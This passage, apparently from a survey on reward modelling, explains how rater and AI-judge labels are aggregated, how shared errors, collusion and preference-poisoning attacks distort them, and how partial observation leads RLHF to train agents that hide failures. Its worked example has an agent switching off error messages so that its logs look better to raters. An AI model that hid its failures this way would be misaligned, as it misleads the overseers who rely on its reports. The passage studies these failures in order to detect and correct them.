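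The verdict depends on how the seats are allocated. In the example with ten raters, a jury with seven seats for the minority view would reverse every contested label. Coyne classes jury learning under authority, but that authority rests on random or representative selection, and here the developer selects the jury. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a site owner who tries out juries until the decisions make more sense to her and her community, and only then invites members to agree on a jury. A developer who stops before that last step is using jurors to extend the developer's own judgment. The jurors' votes are also predictions, mostly based on about 20 labels per person. Taking the median protects against errors about a few jurors, but not against an error that affects most of them.

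### What one score does with mixed preferences

Reward models usually pool all raters' comparisons and learn one score per answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what these scores mean when raters' choices depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, their instructions, or a momentary mistake.

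They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons that it wins against the other answers:

B(a) = average over all other answers b of P(a preferred to b)

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against both B and C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, even though most raters prefer A. A would have scored highest if the comparisons had not included C, which every rater ranks below B.

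This rule can reward raters for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and their favourite, A, would come first.

A Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that leaving the information out is worth 1 point to each of the 80% with high incomes, and including it is worth 10 points to each of the other 20%. Including it has the higher average value, 2 points against 0.8, but it loses 80% of comparisons. If including it were worth only 2 points to each low-income student, leaving it out would have the higher average value, and the comparisons would be the same. The researchers proved that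 one cannot in general tell from comparisons which answer has the higher average value. The rankings by Borda count and by average value agree when hidden context affects all answers in the same random way.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the pooled preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. To fit any one of these results, a model must score the preferred answer 0.69 points higher, but the score differences around the cycle must add up to zero. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model with a more detailed representation of answers loses less information, but may also distinguish more answers whose pooled preferences form such cycles. In their experiments on simulated and real preferences, an intermediate level of detail often gave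 the best fit.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution is a sign that the answer's score depends on something the reward model does not have as an input.

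They tested this on comparisons for which Anthropic had asked some raters to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model was not given the instruction behind each comparison, and the method detected that this information was missing. In the version above, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone, and only 53% on both together.

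The researchers then tested the models on pairs of safe and harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make an AI produce harmful content. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. A distributional model that represented scores as a set of categories preferred the harmful reply in 32% of pairs when the researchers compared average scores, but in 13% when they compared the scores at the bottom 1% of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks came from the cautious scoring rule. The researchers did not train a policy on these scores.

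That rule also changes whose opinion prevails. If two of ten raters find an answer harmful, the bottom 1% of the distribution reflects their view, not that of the other eight. This may be right for dangerous advice, but on matters of taste it lets a small group veto an answer. A wide distribution also doesn't show whether raters have different values or some of them made mistakes.

AI judges can learn distributions as well. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to predict the share p of a population that prefers the second of two answers. For each label y, coded 1 if the rater preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise, the judge received a reward of 1 − (p − y)². If 80% of people prefer the second answer, the average reward is 0.84 for predicting 0.8 and 0.80 for predicting 1. Predicting the true share gives the highest average reward. With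 50,000 labels in total, training on 50,000 comparisons with one label each worked better than training on 5,000 with ten each. But the "population" was an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, so the study did not show that the judges match the spread of human opinion.

### Responses that express no preference

All these methods assume that a rater who gives an answer has an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often false. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no view, and give different answers when asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four categories:

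| Category | Example from their data | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | One rater scored the same noncommittal reply about a celebrity at 87 and 54 | Ask the question more carefully |
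| Measurement artifact: the task or the rater's inattention produces the score | One rater gave 91 and then 50 to a reply that only repeated the prompt | Repair the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Stable answers that fit the rater's other views | Train on it, and preserve disagreement |

They propose four tests. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, present items in a different order, or check whether a rater takes consistent positions on related items. In one data set, raters scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same rater scored two prompts that made the same request in different words, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. These figures come from only three pairs of prompts,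 and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency differently. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They counted raters as inconsistent if their variation within themes was high relative to their variation across the random sets. Removing these raters flipped the majority harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

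This measure cannot distinguish confused raters from discerning ones. A rater who gives 90 to a request for self-harm methods and 10 to a question about preventing self-harm has good reason to score them differently, but the difference increases the rater's measured inconsistency. A rater who gives 95 to every prompt on the subject looks more consistent. The results fit this concern because the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as a bias in unstable judgments, but it could also mean that the filter removes people who draw finer distinctions.

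In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. These changes do not show which raters were right. Demographic and psychological traits predicted inconsistency poorly, so there is little sign that removing inconsistent raters singles out a demographic group. But the removed raters are more permissive, so filtering disproportionately excludes their point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid information, and they leave open whether it improves reward models.

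Repeating identical questions is a safer test. The two dissenters in the example would give the same answers each time, while a rater who clicked at random between two labels would repeat only half of them. A developer could then keep careful raters even when a Dawid–Skene model estimates their accuracy at 50%. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per rater. A consistent rater may still be answering a different question from the one the developer meant, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

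## Shared errors and dishonest raters

Repeating questions can identify raters who click at random, but not a careful rater who gives the same wrong answer every time, or several raters who make the same mistake. Shared mistakes violate the Dawid–Skene model's assumption that raters' answers are independent given the true label, and can cause the model to estimate the highest accuracy for the worst raters.

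### Two raters who make the same mistakes

Take raters A, B and C again, who are right on 90%, 60% and 60% of items. When their errors were independent, B's and C's votes had a correlation of 0.04, and the three-rater equations recovered all three accuracies. Now suppose that B and C tend to go wrong on the same items, so that their votes correlate at 0.5. Each is still right 60% of the time, and each still has a correlation of 0.16 with A. The equations now give

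a(A)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.051

a(B)² = a(C)² = 0.16 × 0.5 / 0.16 = 0.5

These values correspond to accuracies of 61% for A and 85% for B and C, so A, the best rater, now appears to be the worst. B and C agree against A on about 30% of items. In those cases, the fitted model gives their label a 96% probability of being right, but the true figure is 16%. The model's labels are right on 70% of all items, no better than a majority vote, although the model implies 88%. Using A's labels alone would give 90% accuracy.

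More items would not help, because three independent raters with accuracies of 61%, 85% and 85% would produce exactly the same distribution of votes. The cause of the correlation makes no difference. B and C might both trust any answer that cites a source, or C might copy B's label on 48% of items and work alone on the rest, which also gives a correlation of 0.5.

A fourth rater helps only partly. Suppose D is right 90% of the time and errs independently. A and D then correlate at 0.64, B and C at 0.5, and every other pair at 0.16. No four independent raters could produce this pattern, so the developer learns that some raters share errors. But the votes fit two explanations equally well: either A and D are accurate while B and C share errors, or B and C are right 85% of the time while A and D are right 61% of the time and share errors. A hundred gold labels would show which is correct, since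 they measure A's accuracy to within about three percentage points and B's to within about five.

### How many votes a panel of AI judges is worth

Developers often combine several AI judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel. With gold labels, one can record which items each judge gets wrong and calculate the average correlation φ between two judges' errors. A formula from survey statistics then converts k judges into an effective number of independent votes:

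effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average of k positively correlated votes varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent votes, called the effective number. If the correlation φ between judges' votes is 0.39, the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many judges the developer adds.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven developers. On 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, a data set about whether one sentence implies another, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of pairs. Kohli also simulated judges who had the same error rates but erred independently, allowing for some items being harder than others, and the simulated majority was right on about 94%. When all nine real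 judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

The table shows accuracy in percent on this and three other data sets. SNLI uses the same question with other sentences. The question in AlphaNLI is which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and in RewardBench it is which of two AI answers is better.

| Data set | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
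|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The Dawid–Skene model beat the majority vote only on AlphaNLI. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on gold labels changed the result by at most 0.2 points. On three data sets the best single judge did better than any of these methods, though finding that judge also takes gold labels. Choosing judges from different developers made little difference on MNLI, where errors correlated at about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

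Part of the 22-point shortfall on MNLI may come from the gold labels, which are the majority choices of 100 people. Where people disagree, the nine judges may share a defensible reading that differs from the most popular one, and the study counts that as nine errors. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the nine votes were still worth only 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, whose gold labels do not come from a crowd.

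More capable judges seem to share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from RewardBench. Each was right on 91–93% of them, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. On a larger sample, the errors of ten judges built from five small open models correlated at only about 0.2, which makes their ten votes equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

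A higher effective number of votes does not guarantee a more accurate verdict. When Hossain and colleagues added five of the weaker judges to a panel of six frontier models, the panel's effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but majority accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%. The effective number matters more when a developer wants to know how certain a result is. In up to 28% of comparisons between two sets of answers, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference that a test treating each item as one observation did not.

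### Models that allow for shared errors

A rater model can also represent the dependence directly. In Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, the probability of a set of votes depends on pairs of judges as well as on each judge separately:

P(votes given label y) ∝ exp(Σⱼ hⱼ(y) vⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ Wⱼₖ(y) vⱼ vₖ)

Here vⱼ is judge j's vote, 1 or 0, and hⱼ(y) is that judge's tendency to vote 1 when the latent label is y. Wⱼₖ(y) is positive if judges j and k tend to vote 1 together. Setting every W to zero gives the Dawid–Skene model for two labels. If the W values are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with less weight on redundant judges. If the W values differ between labels, the pattern of agreement is also evidence about the label.

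An example shows why that evidence can matter. Suppose that when the right label is 0, each judge independently votes 1 on 30% of items. When the right label is 1, the judges' votes are correlated: 95% of judges vote 1 on most items, but only 5% do on the 20% of items that mislead them. Every judge is better than chance on both labels. On the misleading items, though, a model that assumes independence treats the near-unanimous vote for 0 as overwhelming evidence, and adding judges makes it more confident. The right conclusion is that the label is 1, because if it were 0, about 30% of judges would have voted 1, not 5%. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the best rule's error rate falls to zero as judges are added, while independence-based voting keeps a constant error rate.

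They also tested the model on six AI judges without using gold labels to fit it. It correctly determined whether a passage answers a question for 90% of items, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumes the judges err independently. On toxic comments the figures were 79% and 72%, and on the accuracy of news summaries 68% and 61%. These gains suggest that Kohli goes too far in concluding that no better way of combining votes can make up for correlated judges, since that study did not test a model of this kind.

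The improvement requires more data, because with six judges the full model has 43 numbers to estimate, compared with 13 for the Dawid–Skene model. The fits used between 1,000 and 3,000 items. The full model also cannot resolve the ambiguity in the example with raters A to D. It can represent both explanations perfectly, so without gold labels the result depends on where the fitting starts and on what the developer assumes about the raters.

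Simpler corrections have done less well. Hossain and colleagues tried two rules for deciding which majority verdicts to keep for training. One discounts agreement among judges whose errors correlate, and the other counts only judges who support the verdict and are outside a group known to share a weakness. The second rule helped when the researchers created such a weakness artificially by reversing reference labels on items that judges with a strong position bias tended to get wrong. On eight sets of real fact-checking data, neither rule selected more accurate verdicts than a plain majority. The researchers recommend using about 100 trusted labels to check a rule before relying on it.

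### Biases that human raters share

Human raters appear to share fewer errors than AI judges do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same kinds of sentence are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But that calculation uses the majority choices of the same people as its gold labels, so a mistake that most of them make does not count as an error.

Some of these mistakes could matter a great deal for training AI systems. Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people comparing answers are more likely to choose one that matches the user's views. Raters may also mistake length for thoroughness or an assertive tone for knowledge. If most raters share a bias, a rater model will treat the biased judgments as correct, as in the example of the invented citation.

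*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could be another source of shared error. Raters who spend long periods reading about abuse or violence might come to prefer answers that immediately validate the user's feelings. If a fraction f of labels come from raters affected this way, and the effect raises their probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the average probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a preference of 50% becomes 53%, which adds 0.12 to the fitted reward gap. In the idealised form of RLHF, with a penalty of β = 0.1, that increase would multiply the odds of the validating answer by about 3.3.

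Averaging would not remove this shift even if the raters' states were independent, because all the affected raters move in the same direction. Correlation between raters also makes the average less precise. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels would carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

The hypothesis is plausible but untested. Evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters. They propose two kinds of audit. A company with detailed records could check whether raters' preferences drift during a session, or whether many raters change together after many distressing prompts arrive. Outsiders could give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how early and how strongly the answers validate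 feelings. Even if the outside audit found the predicted pattern, it would not show the cause, since the developer may have wanted a warmer model. An experiment that randomly assigned raters to different working conditions would be much more informative.

### Errors that everyone makes

If all raters make the same mistake, no analysis of their agreement can expose it. Suppose every rater approves answers with invented citations exactly as often as sound answers. The labels then have the same distribution as they would if those citations were real. Any calculation that uses only the labels therefore gives the same result in both cases, whether it counts votes, fits confusion matrices or searches for groups of correlated raters.

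The methods above can detect shared errors only when some raters do not share them. Even calculating the effective number of votes requires gold labels, because nobody can identify a judge's errors without knowing the right answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that held-out labels from the same raters do not help either, because they contain the same bias. The developer needs evidence from a process that does not share the error, such as opening the cited source.

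### Careless and contrary raters

Dishonest raters are easiest to find when they behave the same way on every item. A random clicker who approves 70% of correct answers also approves about 70% of incorrect ones, so the rows of their confusion matrix are identical and their votes get no weight. A rater who reliably gives the wrong label has accuracies below chance, and the model reverses their votes, provided most raters are honest.

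When there are few labels, careless raters can make the combined ratings considerably less accurate. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) expanded panels of five or seven real AI judges with up to eight more that gave random ratings. The panels scored 50 news summaries at a time on a five-point scale. The rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.54 to 0.44 for the average rating and from 0.53 to 0.47 for the Dawid–Skene model, which uses a five-by-five confusion matrix for each judge. Such a matrix has too many entries to estimate from 50 summaries. AGORA, the method that Ahn proposes, stayed between 0.54 and 0.56. It gives each judge one number for how steeply their ratings rise with a summary's latent quality, plus the cut-off points between ratings, and moves that number towards zero for uninformative judges.

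AGORA does not allow a negative steepness, so it can ignore an inverted judge but cannot reverse that judge's ratings. When Ahn added two inverted judges to a panel scoring the full set of summaries, the correlation fell from 0.554 to 0.535. The method also assumes that judges err independently given an item's quality, so it would tend to treat judges who share errors as reliable.

### Collusion and targeted mislabelling

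Colluding raters can escape detection by agreeing with each other. Suppose that two honest raters are each right 80% of the time, while three colluders toss one coin for each item and record the result. The colluders always form the majority, so the Dawid–Skene model estimates that they are perfect. The honest raters' labels are unrelated to the coin, so the model estimates that they are clicking at random. A developer who dismissed raters whose estimated confusion matrices had identical rows, which indicate random clicking, would dismiss the honest raters and keep the colluders.

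Colluders do not need a majority. With three such honest raters and two colluders, the solution that treats the colluders as perfect still has a higher likelihood than the correct one. The colluders' perfect agreement might look suspicious, since two honest raters would agree on only 68% of items, but they can hide it by deliberately disagreeing on a few items.

A rater who mislabels only rare items is also hard to notice, because the errors barely change overall accuracy. Suppose a rater is 90% accurate except on one topic, which makes up 1% of the data, where every label is wrong. Overall accuracy falls to 89.1%. After 1,000 labels, the typical sampling error of an accuracy estimate is about one percentage point, so this drop can't be distinguished from chance. Several honest raters judging the same items can outvote the dishonest one, but preference data often have only one label per comparison.

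A few well-chosen labels can have a large effect. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then reversed the labels on a small subset chosen for its relevance to safe behaviour. Models trained on the altered data scored much worse on safety, but their scores on ordinary conversation hardly changed, so an evaluation of general quality would miss the attack. The attacker in this experiment could use a reward model's internal features and change any label, which most dishonest raters cannot do. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proved that, for a simplified form of DPO, the number of reversed labels must grow at least in proportion to the size of the change the attacker wants.

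Defenders can also use the content of the comparisons. Shi and colleagues used the same internal features to find comparisons that seemed to reward unsafe answers. They removed a small number of these, and the reward models' safety scores improved. Unlike a confusion matrix, this check does not require several labels on the same item.

### Gold items and repeated questions

Gold items are the most direct check on raters, because they do not rely on other raters being honest or independent. They work best when the right answer is clear. With preferences, a careful rater often disagrees with a careful expert. If each chooses the more popular answer 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of comparisons. An otherwise careful rater who clicks at random on a fifth of the comparisons agrees with the expert on 64.4%. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 1,900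 expert labels per rater.

More efficient tests exist in principle, but they still require many comparisons. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many an ideal inspector would need if they knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer. On three of four preference data sets, it took between 100 and 500 comparisons to distinguish a fully careful rater from one who was careless 10–20% of the time. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to check 10–50% of a week's work.

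Developers can check raters without using experts' time by asking each rater some questions twice. If a careful rater repeats their choice 95% of the time, one who is careless on a fifth of the comparisons will repeat it 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated questions are enough to tell them apart. But a rater who always picks the first answer will pass unless the developer swaps the order of the answers when repeating a question, and a rater who deliberately and consistently picks the worse answer on one topic will pass either way.

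Gold items can catch a saboteur only if they cover the affected topic. If a topic makes up 1% of the data, 50 randomly chosen gold items have a 61% chance of missing it. Developers who worry about a particular kind of harm therefore need gold items on that subject, and raters must not be able to recognise them.

Checks can also determine pay. Liu and colleagues compared a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with a payment that rises steadily with measured quality, assuming that raters choose their effort according to what it earns them. Both schemes fall short of what a developer could achieve by observing effort directly. Quadrupling the number of checks reduces the shortfall to about a quarter of its size under the steady payment, but only to slightly less than half under the fixed bonus.

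### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction sets each rater's pay using other raters' answers instead of gold labels. Paying for agreement alone would not work, since everyone could earn the maximum by approving every answer. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed subtracting the agreement that would arise if raters didn't look at the item. In a simple version, a rater earns one point for matching another rater on the same comparison and loses one point if their label on one comparison matches the other rater's label on a different one.

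Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time and either answer is equally likely to be better. They agree on 68% of shared comparisons and 50% of unrelated ones, so each earns the difference, 0.18 points, on average. A rater who becomes 90% accurate earns 0.24. Raters earn nothing on average if they click at random or if they both always choose the first answer.

The scheme discourages laziness, but it can still reward shared errors. If both raters always chose the longer answer, they would agree on every shared comparison and on half of the unrelated ones, earning 0.5 points, nearly three times as much as honest raters. Raters who colluded could earn the same with any other rule that depends on the content. The scheme also requires several labels per comparison, and its scores are noisy. Over 50 comparisons, an honest rater's average would typically vary by about 0.10 points around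 the expected 0.18.

### Asking raters to predict one another

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a method in which people answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

Their example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65% say yes and expect 80% of others to agree. The other 35% know the right answer but also know the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is 76.5% for yes and 23.5% for no. Since 35% actually say no, that answer is surprisingly popular, and the method overturns the majority.

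The same could happen with an AI answer that contains an invented citation. Raters who did not look up the citation would expect nearly everyone to approve the answer. Those who did might reject the answer and predict that few others would check. Rejections would then be more common than the group predicted, although the developer would need more than a handful of raters to measure the difference reliably.

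This works because informed raters know something about the uninformed ones. It can fail when a minority wrongly rejects a view it knows is popular. If 20% of raters reject a true answer, and the others do not expect anyone to reject it, the wrong verdict is surprisingly popular. The method also fails if nobody suspects that the citation is invented, because everyone approves the answer and correctly predicts that the others will too. Predictions also take extra time on every item, and dishonest raters can falsify them.

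## Modelling what the rater saw and believed

The rater models described so far represent how often raters err, and sometimes on which items, but not why. Another kind models what the rater saw and what they concluded from it. It can use a mistake that every rater makes, provided the developer knows what the raters believed.

In 2017, OpenAI researchers described a simulation in which an AI was learning to grasp a ball with a robot hand, and raters judged its attempts from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but raters thought it was grasping the ball and approved, which rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this case to explain how modelling raters' beliefs can help. The raters were wrong about what the hand was doing, but their approval was good evidence of what they wanted. A developer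 who knows what they believed can treat the approval as support for grasping the ball, rather than for putting the hand in front of it. The Dawid–Skene model can't do this because it uses only the labels.

### Judging an agent by its log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when raters see only part of what an AI did. The rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and not the full course of events s. The rater gives each possible course of events a probability B(s | o) and judges the observation by its expected value:

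V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

P(o preferred to o′) = S(V(o) − V(o′))

G(s) is what the course of events is really worth to the rater, and S is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The formula omits a constant for how consistently the rater chooses. Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters compare the values G(s) directly. With unlimited comparisons, it learns V instead, so it trains the policy to produce whatever looks best to the rater.

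In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent sets up a computer. It first installs a graphics driver, which always works and earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that depends on the driver. It earns another 10 points if this succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so the agent loses 6 points for one instead of 5.

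The rater reads only the log. If it mentions the driver and nothing else, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. Suppose the rater thinks these equally likely:

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver installed, then stopped | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed openly | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
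| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, trying openly is worth 3.5 points on average and trying with errors hidden is worth 3. But the rater sees hiding errors as worth 4.5, because each hidden failure looks like −2 instead of −5. Ordinary RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors. Even a rater who suspects hidden failures will favour hiding, unless they believe that more than five in six silent logs conceal a failure.

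A more suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1 point, but the rater values it at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly because nothing is hidden. RLHF therefore trains the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail.

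### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define both problems by comparing a policy with a reference policy, which can be the best possible one. They measure how much the rater overestimates the policy's value on average, counting zero when the rater does not overestimate it. They measure underestimation the same way.

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if the rater overestimates it more than the reference policy and it also looks better to the rater.
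- A policy shows overjustification if the rater underestimates it less than the reference policy but it is truly worse.

In the first case above, average overestimation rises from 0 to 1.5 points. In the second, average underestimation falls from 5.4 points to 0, while the true value falls from 1 to −2.5. Deceptive inflation is a form of rater manipulation.

Ordinary RLHF produces at least one of these problems under three conditions:

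- The course of events fully determines what the rater sees.
- Raters choose as the formula predicts, and the developer has unlimited comparisons.
- The policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy that is truly best, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The argument also applies to DPO.

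The third condition matters because seeing only part of what happens does not by itself cause harm if the best policy also looks best to the rater. The other two conditions are idealisations. Real raters do not calculate expected values over every possible sequence of events, and Lang and colleagues expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in their model.

### Training with the rater's beliefs included

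A developer who knows B(s | o) can fit the formula above instead of the ordinary one, and so learn G instead of V. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater whose beliefs they had specified. They used two settings of the CUDA example and two of a similar one, in which an agent can prove that it installed a package by writing a long log that the rater would rather not read. Ordinary RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four settings, while including the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three.

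It failed in the first CUDA setting, where the trained agent still hid errors. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The rater's choices therefore depend only on the average value of success with errors switched off and ordinary success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. A reward model can fit every choice perfectly and still give success with errors switched off a much higher score than ordinary success, and a policy trained on that score will switch them off. The second CUDA setting had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck.

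### What feedback leaves undetermined

Nobody could write down a rater's probability for every possible course of events in a realistic task, so Lang and Forré assume that raters think in terms of features, such as whether the code works or a proof is correct. This assumption also covers raters who see everything but cannot judge it, such as someone who reads a whole proof and misses an error.

Let tₖ(s) be the extent to which feature k is really present in a course of events, bₖ(o) the extent to which the rater believes it is present, and vₖ the value the rater places on it. Then

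true value of s = Σₖ tₖ(s) vₖ

feedback on o = Σₖ bₖ(o) vₖ

For simplicity, they assume that the rater reports this feedback as an exact number. Both formulas are linear in the values vₖ. The developer knows t, b and the feedback, and wants to find the values to calculate what each course of events is really worth.

If we add some amount uₖ to each value and Σₖ bₖ(o) uₖ is zero for every observation, the feedback does not change, so we cannot tell from any amount of feedback whether the values are v or v + u. If Σₖ tₖ(s) uₖ is also zero for every course of events, the difference has no consequences. The ambiguity is harmful when the first sum is zero for every observation but the second is nonzero for at least one course of events.

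Suppose a rater cares whether a program works and whether it is secure, and always believes that working programs are secure. The rater's feedback on every working program is then the sum of the two values. If that sum is 5, the rater may value working at 3 and security at 2, but the feedback also fits values of 5 and 0, or 10 and −5. A working program with a security hole is worth 3 under the first pair, less than a secure one, but 10 under the last, so a policy trained on the last pair would learn to put security holes in its programs. If working programs really were always secure, all three pairs would give every working program a score of 5, and the choice between them would not matter.

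Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no harmful ambiguity remains. This holds, for instance, if every combination of features that really occurs is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believed in at some point. In the example, one extra item is enough. If the developer shows the rater a working program with an obvious security hole and the rater rates it 3, the value of security must be 2. The developer can simulate such an item instead of taking it from the AI's own work, and so can learn how much security holes matter to raters who would never find one in the AI's real programs.

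To use what it has learned, however, the developer also needs the true features t of the AI's work, which means detecting the holes that the raters missed. A developer with a reliable detector could simply show its findings to the raters. A belief model is more useful when the developer has an internal signal that tracks the holes but cannot put it in a form the raters would understand. If the assumed beliefs b are wrong, the developer will attribute the feedback to the wrong features.

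### Raters who know different things

Differences in knowledge between raters can provide the missing variety of beliefs. A developer can include these differences in the Bradley–Terry model by replacing each answer's score with its expected score given what the rater knows.

Suppose raters compare the earlier answer, which has an invented citation, with one that has no citation and a score of 0. To every rater, a real citation is worth 1 point and an invented one −3. Raters who don't look the citation up think it is 95% likely to be real, so they expect the answer to be worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points and prefer it 69% of the time. Raters who look it up see that it is invented and prefer the answer only 5% of the time.

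If one rater in ten looks up the citation, the pooled preference is 63% and an ordinary reward model gives the answer a score of about 0.5. A developer who knows who looked it up, for example from a record of the pages each rater opened, can fit the two groups separately. The choices of the raters who checked give the value of an invented citation, −3. The other raters' choices then give the value of a real one, (0.8 + 0.05 × 3)/0.95 = 1.

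A simpler adjustment multiplies the score gap by a number for how much each rater knows:

P(A preferred to B) = S(κⱼ × (r(A) − r(B)))

When κⱼ is close to zero, rater j's choices are nearly random and have little influence on the scores. This suits raters who guess because they don't know the answer, but not those who are misled by their ignorance. If every κⱼ is positive, all raters must lean towards the same answer, so no scores can fit both the 69% and the 5%.

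To include beliefs explicitly, the developer has to know that raters who do not check a citation think it is 95% likely to be real. Gold labels cannot measure this because they only establish whether the citation is real. Asking raters for their estimate would be more direct. The calculation also assumes that both groups place the same value on citations. Raters who check may care more about accuracy than those who do not, and part of the difference in their choices would then reflect their values.

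### Building a belief model from a language model

Developers do not have a list of the features that raters think in, so they cannot specify the true belief model exactly. Lang and Forré show that developers can recover the same values for everything the AI does by using a substitute that is complete and covers the true model. A substitute covers the true model if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the true model allows.

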